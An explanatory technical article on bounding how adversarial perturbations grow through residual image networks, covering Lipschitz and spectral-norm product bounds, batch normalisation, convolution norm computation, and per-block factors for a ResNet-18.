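# How perturbations grow through residual networks: spectral-norm bounds and adversarial robustness

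## Residual networks, perturbations and norms

A residual network is a neural network in which each block adds a correction to the numbers it receives, whereas an ordinary network replaces them at each layer. The design came out of image classification in 2015, and Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, describe it as the backbone of many leading models. A carefully chosen change to an image, too small for a person to notice, can make an image classifier err, whether or not the classifier is residual. Because a residual network works by addition, we can follow such a change block by block and limit how far the features (the numbers inside the network) can move after D blocks when the input moves by a distance ε. The usual upper limit is a product with one factor per block, and each factor depends on how much that block's weights can stretch a vector.

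### What a residual block computes

Take the features at some point in the network as one long vector x. The basic block of He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, multiplies x by a weight matrix W_1, sets every negative entry of the result to zero, multiplies by a second matrix W_2, and then adds the original x back:

y = x + W_2 ReLU(W_1 x)

The zeroing step is called ReLU, and the formula leaves out constant offsets. In an image network, the two multiplications are convolutions, which slide a small filter of weights across the image. A convolution is linear, so it can be written as multiplication by a very large matrix, and what follows about matrices applies to it too.

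The learned part of the block, here W_2 ReLU(W_1 x), is the residual branch. The path that carries x around it is the skip connection. With F_k for the branch of block k and x_k for the features entering that block, the general form is

x_{k+1} = x_k + h_k F_k(x_k)

The factor h_k is the step size. It equals 1 in a standard residual network, but some designs vary it. For example, *Dynamical System Inspired Adaptive Time Stepping Controller for Residual Network Families* (2019) adjusts the step sizes during training along with the weights. The name comes from the forward Euler method, which uses the same formula to solve a differential equation numerically, adding the step size times the current slope at each step.

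Real networks depart from this form in two places. The original block applies one more ReLU after the addition, so the skip connection does not quite pass x_k intact to the next block. He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, moved that ReLU inside the branch, which makes the formula exact, and trained a network of 1,001 layers that way. The skip connection also cannot be the identity in the few blocks where the features change size. He and colleagues count two such blocks in their networks for small images and three in their networks for large ones. Everywhere else, the features after many blocks are the starting features plus the sum of all the branch outputs in between.

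He and colleagues used skip connections in 2015 because adding layers to a plain network could raise its error. On CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small images in ten classes, they found that a plain network of 56 layers had a higher training error than one of 20, so overfitting could not be the cause. On ImageNet, with over a million labelled photographs, going from 18 to 34 plain layers raised the error from 27.94% to 28.54%. The deeper network could in principle copy the shallower one and let its extra layers pass their input through unchanged, but training did not find that solution. With a skip connection, passing the input through only requires the branch weights to go to zero. As the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) puts it, the layers need to learn only the difference between the desired output and the input. With skip connections, the 34-layer network had an error of 25.03%, compared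 with 27.88% for the 18-layer network. Shortcuts were an older idea. Highway networks, which appeared at about the same time, had shortcuts with learned gates that could close, while the 2015 shortcuts have no gates or parameters. He and colleagues also measured the branch outputs and found them smaller in deeper networks, which gives some support to the idea that residual networks make many small corrections.

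### Adversarial perturbations and how to measure them

An adversarial perturbation is a small input change chosen to make the network err. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change r that would give an image x a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel in its valid range. They could not solve this problem exactly, so they used an approximate optimiser. It succeeded on every sample they tried, in every network they studied, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals by eye. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a method that needs much less computation. It computes the gradient of the network's loss with respect to the input, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel by the same small amount in the direction of its sign.

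Calling a perturbation small requires a norm, which is a measure of a vector's size. The Euclidean norm of a perturbation δ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and the maximum norm is the largest absolute value among its entries. The two norms can rank the same pair of perturbations in opposite orders. For example, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 entries. Shifting every entry by 1/255 of the brightness range, the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, gives a maximum norm of about 0.004 and a Euclidean norm of about 1.5. Shifting a single entry across the full range gives 1 for both norms. Goodfellow and colleagues preferred the maximum norm, arguing that a classifier should not react to changes smaller than the precision of the image. The analysis of residual networks mostly uses the Euclidean norm, which is written below as ‖δ‖ without a subscript.

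Now the question can take a precise form. Let x_0 be the clean features entering the first block and x_0 + δ_0 the perturbed ones, with ‖δ_0‖ = ε. Run both through the network and write δ_k for the difference between the perturbed and clean features entering block k, so that δ_D is the difference after all D blocks. The amplification factor of the network is ‖δ_D‖/ε, and that of block k is ‖δ_{k+1}‖/‖δ_k‖. (An image network usually has a convolution before its first block and a classifier after its last, and these stretch perturbations by factors of their own.) Subtracting the clean update from the perturbed one gives

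δ_{k+1} = δ_k + h_k [F_k(x_k + δ_k) − F_k(x_k)]

The skip connection passes the old difference on unchanged, and the branch adds a term to it. How much the difference can grow depends on the size and direction of that term.

### One matrix by hand

The simplest branch is a single matrix, and a two-dimensional example shows most of the important behavior. Let W have first row (0.8, 1.2) and second row (0, 0.8).

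The spectral norm ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch any vector in Euclidean length. The squared length of Wv is vᵀ(WᵀW)v, so ‖W‖ is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of WᵀW. This matrix has rows (0.64, 0.96) and (0.96, 2.08), and its eigenvalues solve λ² − 2.72λ + 0.4096 = 0, which gives 2.56 and 0.16. Their square roots, 1.6 and 0.4, are the singular values of W, so ‖W‖ = 1.6.

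W stretches vectors most in the direction of (1, 2), which it sends to (3.2, 1.6). This is 1.6 times (2, 1), a vector of the same length as (1, 2). In the perpendicular direction, W sends (2, −1) to (0.4, −0.8), or 0.4 times (1, −2), so a perturbation in that direction loses 60% of its length.

Bounds on growth use singular values because eigenvalues don't show short-term growth. An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scale factor. W has one such direction, (1, 0), with eigenvalue 0.8, counted twice. Because 0.8 is below 1, repeatedly applying W eventually shrinks any vector toward zero. But (1, 2) first grows, reaching about 2.4 times its original length at the fourth application. A network has a limited number of blocks, each with its own weights, so this eventual decay may never occur.

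### From matrices to whole branches

A residual branch is not linear, and its amplification factor depends on where the input lies. The Lipschitz constant deals with this by taking the worst case. For a function F it is the smallest number L such that

‖F(u) − F(v)‖ ≤ L ‖u − v‖

for every pair of inputs u and v. Luo and colleagues distinguish a global constant, which covers all possible inputs, from a local one, which covers only pairs in a stated region, such as a ball around one image. For a linear function the two agree and equal the spectral norm. For others they can be very different. The function x² has local constant 2 on the interval from −1 to 1 and no finite constant on the whole line. Dot-product self-attention, the core operation of the transformers behind large language models, has the same trouble, since its amplification can grow without limit as the input gets larger. L_k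 stands for the Lipschitz constant of the branch F_k, leaving out the step size.

The Jacobian gives the picture at a single input. It is the matrix J of first derivatives of F at x, and for very small δ

F(x + δ) ≈ F(x) + Jδ

so the spectral norm of J is the largest amplification factor for tiny perturbations at that point. Over a region without gaps or dents (a convex one), the largest such value is the local Lipschitz constant.

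Applying a ReLU after the matrix W shows the difference. At x = (1, 1), both entries of Wx are positive, so the ReLU changes nothing. The Jacobian is W, and a small perturbation along (1, 2) grows by a factor of 1.6. At x = (−1, −1), both entries are negative, so the ReLU outputs zero. The Jacobian is the zero matrix, and small perturbations vanish. The global Lipschitz constant is still 1.6 because it bounds growth at all inputs, including (1, 1). If this function were a residual branch, a small perturbation at (−1, −1) would still pass through the block via the skip connection.

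### Random and chosen perturbations

With the 2×2 matrix W, choosing the perturbation's direction at random makes only a moderate difference. W lengthens the perturbation in about three in five directions and shortens it in the rest. The root-mean-square factor is 1.17, compared with 1.6 for the direction that grows most.

The difference is much larger in high dimensions. For example, a matrix acting on 10,000 dimensions might have one singular value of 1.6 and all the others 0.4. A random unit vector has a component of typical size 1/√10,000, or 0.01, along the one direction that grows, so its length shrinks to almost exactly 0.4. An attacker who knows the matrix can choose a unit vector along that direction, and its length grows to 1.6.

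Goodfellow and colleagues made a similar calculation for a single weight vector w with n entries of average size m. If every input entry moves by ε in the direction of the matching weight's sign, the output shifts by εmn. If the signs of the input changes are random, the contributions mostly cancel. The expected shift is then zero, and for weights of equal size the typical shift is εm√n. The aligned shift is √n times larger than the typical random one, a factor of 388 for a 224 by 224 colour image.

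The square root also appears in the size of perturbation needed to cause a misclassification. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved that for linear classifiers in d dimensions, random noise must be larger than the worst-case perturbation by a factor of order √d to do comparable harm. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended this to nonlinear classifiers, provided that the boundary between two classes is nearly flat close to the image. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018) reports gaps of the same order for other kinds of noise, including in tests of a deep network on ImageNet.

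Experiments on handwritten digits show how wide the gap is between adversarial and random perturbations. Szegedy and colleagues trained a small network that misread 2% of its test digits. Adversarial perturbations with an average size of 0.062 per pixel (pixel values run from 0 to 1) raised the error to 100%, while Gaussian noise of almost the same size, 0.06, raised it to only 2.2%. Training on noise also gives little protection against adversarial images. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a digit classifier that failed on 89.4% of adversarial images. Training with random shifts of each pixel reduced this to 86.2%, while training on adversarial images reduced it to 17.9%.

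Partly random noise can still be dangerous. Fawzi and colleagues also studied an attacker who can search only within a random m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space. The perturbation then has to be about √(d/m) times as large as the unrestricted one, so an attacker with access to 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only about 10 times as large. They tested the formula on four trained classifiers, using 1,000 images for each and subspaces down to 1% of the input dimension. The measured sizes were on average within 10% of the prediction. Those classifiers had no skip connections, but the argument relies on how flat the class boundary is, so it would also apply to a residual network with an equally flat boundary.

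## The product bound on perturbation growth

The bound starts from the difference between the perturbed and clean recursions:

δ_{k+1} = δ_k + h_k [F_k(x_k + δ_k) − F_k(x_k)]

By the triangle inequality, the length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths:

‖δ_{k+1}‖ ≤ ‖δ_k‖ + h_k ‖F_k(x_k + δ_k) − F_k(x_k)‖

The Lipschitz constant of the branch limits the last term to h_k L_k ‖δ_k‖, so

‖δ_{k+1}‖ ≤ (1 + h_k L_k) ‖δ_k‖

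This holds at every block. After two blocks the difference is at most (1 + h_1 L_1)(1 + h_0 L_0) ε, and after all D blocks

‖δ_D‖ ≤ ε ∏ (1 + h_k L_k)

with k running from 0 to D − 1. This is the product bound.

A local Lipschitz constant can replace the global one if it holds on a region containing both the clean and the perturbed features. By the derivation above, the perturbed features at block k lie within ε(1 + h_0 L_0)⋯(1 + h_{k−1} L_{k−1}) of the clean features x_k, so a ball of that radius around x_k is enough. The radius never decreases with depth, so local constants help less in the later blocks.

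### The exponential form, and 27 blocks

For any number t, 1 + t ≤ e^t. Applying this to each factor gives a looser bound that depends only on a sum:

‖δ_D‖ ≤ ε exp(Σ h_k L_k)

Chu, Wei and Zhao (2020), in *Towards Natural Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, derived this form for a network with one step size h and one Lipschitz constant K. After n blocks, the amplification factor is at most (1 + hK)^n, which is at most e^{nhK}. If the network takes more, smaller steps while nh stays fixed, the bound e^{nhK} does not change.

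A standard residual network, which has step size h = 1 and uses ReLU, also has a bound, though it can be enormous. Chu and colleagues argued that such a network loses this protection because of its step size and because ReLU breaks the continuity that their theorem requires. But ReLU is continuous (only its slope jumps), and no step of the derivation needs a small h.

ResNet-56, a 56-layer network for small images, shows how enormous. He and colleagues count 54 two-layer blocks in the 110-layer version, and the same count gives 27 blocks for 56 layers. Suppose that every branch has L_k = 1 and every skip connection is the identity. The limits on the amplification factor are then:

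| Step size h | Product bound, (1 + h)^27 | Exponential form, e^(27h) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 × 10^8 | 5.3 × 10^11 |
| 1/√27 ≈ 0.19 | 116 | 181 |
| 0.1 | 13 | 15 |
| 1/27 ≈ 0.037 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

At h = 1, the bound allows a perturbation of norm 0.01 to grow to 1.3 million, which is too large to be a useful limit. At h = 1/D, the product stays below e ≈ 2.72 for any number of blocks. At h = 1/√D, it grows with depth, but far more slowly than at h = 1. These results assume that L_k stays at 1 as h changes, but L_k may change when the network is trained with a different h.

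An upper bound alone does not show that growth occurs. For example, three networks of 27 blocks with h = 1 and L_k = 1 for every branch have the same product bound, 2^27, but different growth. If every branch computes F(x) = x, each block doubles the perturbation, and the network reaches the bound exactly. If every branch computes F(x) = −x, the first block sends every input to zero and the perturbation disappears. If every branch rotates its input by 90° in the plane, each block multiplies the perturbation's length by √2, for a total factor of about 11,600.

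Szegedy and colleagues also noted that, for networks without skip connections, a large bound does not imply that adversarial examples exist, but a small enough bound rules them out. The required bound depends on how far apart the class scores are.

### Proposition 1 and its premises

To use the product bound, one needs a value for L_k. Yang, Wu and colleagues put the spectral norm of the block's weights in its place, in Proposition 1 of *Dynamical System Inspired Adaptive Time Stepping Controller for Residual Network Families*. With y_j for the features, W_j for the weight matrix and Δt_j for the step size of block j, it reads

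‖y_D^ε − y_D‖ ≤ ε ∏ (1 + ‖W_j‖₂ Δt_j)

where y^ε marks the perturbed features and ‖·‖₂ is the spectral norm. The proof follows the steps above, except that it has to show that ‖W_j‖₂ really does limit how much the branch can amplify. It gets there by simplifying the branch, and the simplifications differ a lot in how much they matter.

The proof assumes that each branch has a single weight matrix. The original block of He and colleagues has two, W_1 and W_2, and the residual networks in Yang and colleagues' experiments have two or three convolutions per block. For two matrices the right constant is the product ‖W_2‖‖W_1‖, and using only one of the norms can give a false bound. For example, if W_1 and W_2 are both twice the identity and h = 1, the branch multiplies positive inputs by 4 and the block multiplies them by 5, but a formula with one norm gives a limit of 3. The proposition as stated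 therefore needs the single-matrix assumption, though it is easy to repair by using the product of the norms.

In their proof, Yang and colleagues represent ReLU as a diagonal matrix A of zeros and ones, which turns the branch into the linear map AW. They set an entry of A to one where the corresponding entry of y is positive. This is a slip, because the branch applies W first, so A should depend on the signs of Wy. For example, with the 2×2 matrix from the previous section (rows (0.8, 1.2) and (0, 0.8)), the input (−1, 1) has one negative entry, but W maps it to (0.4, 0.8), which ReLU leaves unchanged. The bound still holds because any diagonal matrix of zeros and ones has spectral norm at most 1, so ‖AW‖ ≤ ‖W‖ whichever signs one uses.

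The proof also assumes that the perturbation is so small that the branch acts linearly on it. No entry then changes sign between the clean and perturbed features, so the same matrix A applies to both. Relying on this assumption would be awkward, because the perturbation would have to stay small at every block, while the bound allows it to grow by a factor of up to 10^8 across the blocks.

Fortunately the premise is unnecessary. For any two numbers a and b,

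ReLU(a) − ReLU(b) = s(a − b)

for some s between 0 and 1. If both numbers are positive, s is 1. If both are negative, s is 0. If a = 3 and b = −1, the left side is 3 and a − b is 4, so s is 0.75. A diagonal matrix of such values can replace A exactly, and its spectral norm is again at most 1. In other words, ReLU is 1-Lipschitz, and ‖W‖ limits the amplification of perturbations of every size. Szegedy and colleagues used this property for ordinary layers in 2013, and Chu and colleagues wrote it out for residual branches.

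The proof omits batch normalisation, which the networks in question apply between W and the ReLU. Batch normalisation rescales each feature using statistics of the training data, and its scale factors can exceed 1. The Lipschitz constant of the actual branch can therefore be larger than ‖W‖, and the proposition does not cover such a branch unless L_k includes the rescaling.

The proof leaves out two details of real networks that are easier to handle. The original block applies an extra ReLU after the addition, but this cannot enlarge a difference, so the bound still holds. In the few blocks where the features change size, a matrix S_k replaces the identity on the skip connection, and the factor becomes ‖S_k‖ + h_k L_k.

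### Why the bound never falls below 1

A plain network has no skip connections to carry the old difference along. Szegedy and colleagues bounded the amplification factor of such a network by the product of the spectral norms alone:

‖δ_D‖ ≤ ε ∏ ‖W_k‖

They calculated the norms for the eight weight layers of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and found values between 2.75 and 11. Their product is about 790,000, not counting the network's normalisation layers. So a plain network can have a huge bound too, but it can also have a small one. If all eight norms were 0.9, the product would be 0.43, which would prove that every perturbation shrinks by more than half.

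A residual network with eight blocks, h = 1 and L_k = 0.9 has a product bound of 1.9^8, or about 170. Each factor 1 + h_k L_k is at least 1, and equals 1 only if the step size is zero or the branch is constant. The bound therefore can't show that a residual network shrinks perturbations. For example, a block with h = 1 and branch F(x) = −x/2 halves every difference between inputs, but its factor in the bound is 1.5. The bound misses the shrinkage because the triangle inequality ignores the direction of the branch's contribution.

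If the skip connection multiplies its input by λ < 1, the factor becomes λ + h_k L_k, which can be below 1. He et al. tried λ = 0.5 in a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, though they were studying training, not adversarial perturbations. Test error rose from 6.61% to 12.35% when the branch was also halved, and to above 20%, which they counted as a failure, when the branch was left at full strength. They explained that the product of the λs shrinks exponentially with depth and blocks the gradient through the skip connections. The identity connection that contributes the 1 to each factor of the bound is therefore also what makes very deep networks trainable.

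### The bound as a sum over routes

Multiplying out the product shows where its size comes from. Write a_k for h_k L_k. With three blocks,

(1 + a_0)(1 + a_1)(1 + a_2) = 1 + (a_0 + a_1 + a_2) + (a_0 a_1 + a_0 a_2 + a_1 a_2) + a_0 a_1 a_2

There is one term for each subset of the blocks, so three blocks give eight terms and D blocks give 2^D. Each subset corresponds to a route through the network that enters the branches in the subset and skips the others. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, proposed viewing residual networks as collections of routes of different lengths. To support this, they deleted single branches from a trained network of 54 blocks. Each deletion removes half of the routes, but the error hardly changed except at the blocks where the features change size. Deleting any one layer of a plain 15-layer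 network reduced its accuracy to chance.

Taken literally, the picture works only for linear branches. In a nonlinear network the third branch acts on the sum of everything that came before, and its output does not split into one piece per route. Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, worked out what replaces the simple sum. For a common step size λ, the features after all the blocks are

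x + λ Σ F_i(x) + λ² Σ F′_j(x) F_i(x) + …

where the second sum runs over pairs with block i before block j, and F′_j is the Jacobian of F_j. Higher terms involve higher derivatives of the branches.

For very small perturbations, however, the sum over routes is exact. The Jacobian of the whole stack is the product of the matrices I + h_k J_k, where I is the identity and J_k is the Jacobian of branch k at the clean features. Expanding this product gives a sum of 2^D matrix products, one per route. The product bound is the sum of upper bounds on their norms. A network can reach it only if every route stretches the perturbation as much as its branches allow and all the results point in the same direction.

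In the 27-block example with h = 1, all 134 million routes contribute equally to the bound, and most of them pass through about half of the branches. With h = 0.1, routes that pass through at most four branches account for 91% of the bound.

Veit and colleagues made a similar measurement of gradients in their network of 54 blocks. They took 1,000 measurements for each route length, each time sending the gradient back along one randomly chosen route and recording its norm at the input. The norm fell roughly exponentially with the number of branches on the route. After weighting by the number of routes of each length, almost all of the gradient came from routes through 5 to 17 branches, which make up 0.45% of all routes. If every branch passed on the same fraction of the gradient, a distribution centred on 11 branches would imply a fraction of about a quarter. This suggests that trained branches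 typically amplify much less than L_k = 1 would allow, although these gradients came from training images, and an attacker looks for the worst direction.

The number of routes also affects whether a network can be trained. Dherin and Munn trained networks without batch normalisation on CIFAR-10. With λ = 1, a network of 10 blocks reached 85% accuracy, but training froze or diverged with 100 blocks. With λ = 1/n for n blocks, the terms with k branches sum to order 1/k!, and a network of 1,000 blocks reached 82%. The larger value λ = 1/√n raised this to 87%. Dherin and Munn attribute the failures at λ = 1 to the growing number of terms, which can make the features explode. These failures are consistent with large perturbation growth in unscaled networks, but they did not measure it.

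### Gradients and generalisation

Backpropagation passes through the same blocks in reverse, and the same factors limit what it can do. If g_k is the gradient of the loss with respect to x_k, then

g_k = (I + h_k J_k)ᵀ g_{k+1}

A matrix and its transpose have the same spectral norm, and the norm of I + h_k J_k is at most 1 + h_k L_k. Multiplying over the blocks gives

‖g_0‖ ≤ ‖g_D‖ ∏ (1 + h_k L_k)

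A very small perturbation δ_0 with norm at most ε changes the loss by about g_0 · δ_0, which is at most ‖g_0‖ε. If the network has a small product and a modest gradient at its last block, ‖g_0‖ is also small, so to first order an attacker can change the loss only slightly.

*Towards Robust ResNet* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2019) derives a factor of this kind for a single block with batch normalisation, but proves only a much looser limit for the whole network. That limit is (√d + hC)^D, where d is the number of features, D is the number of blocks, and C bounds the norm of each branch's Jacobian. The √d is the Frobenius norm of the identity matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), whereas the identity's spectral norm is 1. With 10,000 features and 27 blocks, the looser limit is 10^54 even when h = 0 and the blocks leave their input unchanged.

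In the forward direction Zhang and colleagues proved a bound that adds where the product bound multiplies:

‖δ_D‖ ≤ ε + hDM

Here M limits how far the perturbation can move a branch's output, regardless of the perturbation's size. This bound grows only linearly with depth, but it does not go to zero with ε. With h = 0.1, D = 27 and M = 1, it allows a perturbation of norm 0.01 to grow to 2.71, while the product bound with L_k = 1 limits it to 0.13. For a perturbation of norm 10, this bound is tighter, at 12.7 compared with 131 for the product bound. Adversarial perturbations are small, so the product bound is usually more informative.

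The product also appears in learning theory. Xiao, Sun and Luo (2023), in *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, studied how much worse a network can do against attacks on new images than on its training images. Their limit on this gap, apart from factors for depth and width and a small additive term, is of order

(B + ε) √Φ / (γ √m)

where B is the largest norm of a clean image, m is the number of training images, and γ is the margin required on the training images. For a plain network, Φ contains the product of the squared norms ‖W_i‖². For a residual network with one matrix per block, (1 + ‖W_i‖)² takes the place of ‖W_i‖², so that after the square root the product bound with h = 1 reappears.

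These bounds are far too large to be useful for prediction. Xiao and colleagues report values above 10^9 for plain VGG networks on CIFAR-10, but a gap between two error rates cannot exceed 1. They also found that Φ was significantly larger in VGG networks after adversarial training than after standard training. Adversarial training usually makes a network harder to attack, so a larger product of norms does not by itself indicate a less robust network.

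## Computing the bound for real residual blocks

Computing L_k for a block of a real image network requires combining the norms of its convolutions with the batch normalisation that follows each one. The norm of a convolution takes care to compute, and the most common method underestimates it.

### Folding in batch normalisation

After training, batch normalisation multiplies each channel of the features by a fixed number and adds a fixed offset. The multiplier is γ/σ, where γ is a learned scale and σ is the channel's standard deviation, estimated during training. (A tiny constant added to the variance prevents division by zero.) The offsets cancel when one subtracts the clean features from the perturbed ones, so only the multipliers matter. Let B_1 and B_2 be the diagonal matrices that hold them. Apart from offsets, the branch of the original block is

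F(x) = B_2 W_2 ReLU(B_1 W_1 x)

and since ReLU is 1-Lipschitz,

L_k ≤ ‖B_2 W_2‖ ‖B_1 W_1‖

A branch with three convolutions gets a third factor.

The product of the four separate norms, ‖B_2‖‖W_2‖‖B_1‖‖W_1‖, is also a valid bound, but it is looser because the norm of a product is at most the product of the norms. For example, suppose W multiplies the first channel by 4 and the second by 0.5, and the normalisation B multiplies them by 0.25 and 2. Together they leave every vector unchanged, so ‖BW‖ = 1, but ‖B‖‖W‖ = 2 × 4 = 8. With two such layers, the separate norms give 64, while the correct constant is 1. Trained networks probably have some of this cancellation, since a channel with large weights tends to have a large σ and therefore a small multiplier.

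In the bound, the multipliers between the two convolutions can go on either side of the ReLU. As in the repaired proof of Proposition 1, a diagonal matrix A with entries between 0 and 1 describes the effect of the ReLU on the difference between two inputs. Diagonal matrices commute, so AB_1 = B_1A, and ‖B_2 W_2 B_1‖‖W_1‖ is also a valid bound. One can compute both bounds and keep the smaller. The same reordering helps with the 2016 version of the block, where a normalisation and a ReLU come before the first convolution.

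In *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023) give the constant of batch normalisation as the largest |γ|/σ and note that calculations for whole networks rarely include it. Leaving it out makes the result hard to interpret, because doubling all the weights of a convolution and recomputing the statistics doubles both ‖W‖ and σ but leaves BW unchanged. In *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*, Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018) trained a 32-layer residual network with batch normalisation on CIFAR-10, and its convolutions had norms between 2.5 and 2.8. When they forced every norm down to 0.1 during training, the test error rose only from 6.2% to 6.7%, probably because the normalisation made up for most of the reduction.

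### The norm of a convolution

The product bound needs the spectral norm of each convolution as a map from the whole input image to the whole output. A convolution with a k×k kernel computes each output pixel from a k×k window of the input, and programs often store the kernel as a matrix with one row per output channel and one column for each weight in the window. Some methods for controlling norms during training use the spectral norm of this matrix. But as *Towards Practical Control of Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (2022) explains, the matrix describes only the map from one window to one output pixel.

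For example, a 3×3 kernel of ones with one input and one output channel reshapes to a row of nine ones, whose norm is √9 = 3. The convolution itself has norm 9 with circular padding, where a window that runs off one edge continues at the opposite edge. It turns an image whose pixels are all 1 into one whose pixels are all 9, which multiplies the image's norm by 9, and no image's norm grows by a larger factor.

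The two norms differ because windows overlap. Let R be the norm of the reshaped kernel (for stride 1, where the window moves one pixel at a time). Each output pixel has length at most R times that of its window. Adding up the squared lengths over all windows counts every input pixel k² times, so the whole output has length at most kR times that of the input. In the other direction, an image that is blank except for the window that R stretches most already grows by at least R. So

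R ≤ ‖W‖ ≤ kR

The kernel of ones reaches the upper limit, and a kernel with a single nonzero weight reaches the lower one. The reshaped norm can therefore be too small by a factor of up to 3 for each 3×3 convolution, or up to 9 for a branch with two of them. A product bound built from it may be false. Multiplying the reshaped norm by k gives a valid upper bound for each convolution, though often a loose one.

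### Power iteration, the Fourier method and Gram iteration

In principle, one could write out the convolution's matrix and compute its singular values directly. With 64 channels and 56 by 56 pixels, this matrix is 200,704 by 200,704. According to Sedghi and colleagues, the computation takes on the order of n⁶m³ operations for m channels and an n×n image, which is impractical for networks of ordinary size.

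Power iteration estimates ‖W‖ without building the matrix of W. It starts from a random vector u, applies W and then its transpose, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats. Each round strengthens the component of u along the direction that W stretches most, so ‖Wu‖ approaches ‖W‖. For a convolution, a round takes about as much computation as two convolutions, on the order of n²m²k² operations. Power iteration works for any padding and stride, as does the method for limiting norms during adversarial training that Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018) present in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*.

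Power iteration does not give a guaranteed upper bound on ‖W‖, because it approaches the norm from below. Its estimate is ‖Wu‖ for some unit vector u, which is never larger than ‖W‖. For the 2×2 matrix from the first section, which has norm 1.6, starting from the vector (1, 0) gives estimates of 0.8, 1.588 and 1.59995. Convergence is slower when the second singular value is close to the first. Delattre and colleagues tested power iteration on 100 random matrices of size 2000 by 1000. The estimate was on average 3.3% too low after 10 rounds and 0.14% too low after 100, and some matrices needed up to 5,000 rounds to converge fully. Methods that limit norms during training often run only one round per update. If the estimate were 3.3% too low for each of the 54 convolutions in a 27-block network, the product of the estimates would be too small by a factor of about six.

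The Fourier method of Sedghi and colleagues gives the exact singular values of a convolution with circular padding and stride 1. Such a convolution treats every position alike, so it acts separately on each spatial frequency. Padding the kernel with zeros to the size of the image and taking its two-dimensional Fourier transform gives one m×m matrix for each of the n² frequencies. The singular values of the convolution are the singular values of all these matrices. For the kernel of ones, each matrix is a single number, which is 9 (the sum of the weights) at frequency zero and smaller in absolute value at every other frequency. The method takes on the order of n²m²(m + log n) operations.

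Gram iteration, which Delattre and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the Frobenius norm. This is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so it can't be smaller than the largest one. Replacing a matrix G by GᵀG squares every singular value, and after a few repetitions the largest one dominates the sum. Taking the matching root at the end undoes the squaring. After t − 1 squarings the estimate is

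(s_1^(2^t) + s_2^(2^t) + …)^(1/2^t)

where s_1, s_2 and so on are the singular values of the original matrix. This is at least s_1 for every t. For the 2×2 matrix, with singular values 1.6 and 0.4, the estimates are 1.649, 1.602 and 1.600003. One can therefore stop at any point and still have an upper bound, apart from rounding error. On the random matrices, 10 iterations gave an error of less than 0.001%, always on the high side.

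For convolutions, Delattre and colleagues apply Gram iteration to the small matrices from the Fourier method. Each iteration takes on the order of n²m³ operations, but these are matrix products, which graphics processors compute quickly. Their method took 0.04 seconds for all the convolutions of ResNet-18, an 18-layer network for ImageNet. The Fourier method with exact singular values took 185 seconds and gave the same network bound to two decimal places.

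Both Fourier-based methods assume circular padding, but most image networks pad with zeros. The difference is usually small. On a 32 by 32 image, the kernel of ones has norm 8.95 with zero padding and 9 with circular padding. However, the circular value isn't always larger. For one layer of ResNet-18, Delattre and colleagues list 4.39 against a zero-padding reference of 4.41, although they write that their values for this network are always above the reference. They computed the reference with 100 rounds of power iteration, which can only underestimate the norm, so the true norm with zero padding is at least about 4.41 and 4.39 is not an upper bound.

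*Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen, 2024) gives two upper bounds for zero-padded convolutions. The first multiplies the circular value by a correction factor, which is close to 1 when the image is large compared with the kernel. The second bounds the zero-padded norm directly by convolving the kernel with itself at each iteration instead of using the Fourier transform. For a 3×3 kernel, a simple alternative is to compute the circular norm for an image one pixel wider and taller. This is also an upper bound, because if the extra row and column are blank, wrapping around the edge has the same effect as reading zeros.

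A block that halves the size of the features has a convolution with stride 2, which moves two pixels at a time. *Existence, Stability and Scalability of Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) reports no practical algorithm for computing all the singular values in this case and uses power iteration for the largest and smallest. For the product bound, the norm at stride 1 is enough, because a larger stride computes the same output and discards some of the pixels, which cannot increase the norm.

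### Downsampling blocks and the numbers for ResNet-18

In a downsampling block, which changes the size of the features, the factor is ‖S_k‖ + h_k L_k, where S_k is the matrix on the skip connection. Some designs keep ‖S_k‖ at 1. For example, He and colleagues' networks for small images keep every second pixel and fill the new channels with zeros, which cannot increase the difference between two inputs. ResNet-18 instead uses a learned convolution with a 1×1 kernel. For such a kernel, the reshaped norm equals the norm of the convolution because the windows don't overlap.

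Delattre and colleagues list the norms of all the convolutions in a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. From these one can calculate the factor for each of the eight blocks, with h = 1 and without the batch normalisation:

| Block | Norms of the two convolutions | Norm of skip connection | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00, 5.34 | 1 | 33 |
| 2 | 7.00, 3.82 | 1 | 28 |
| 3 | 4.71, 5.72 | 1.91 | 29 |
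| 4 | 4.39, 4.89 | 1 | 22 |
| 5 | 7.39, 6.58 | 1.21 | 50 |
| 6 | 6.36, 7.68 | 1 | 50 |
| 7 | 9.99, 9.09 | 2.05 | 93 |
| 8 | 17.60, 7.48 | 1 | 133 |

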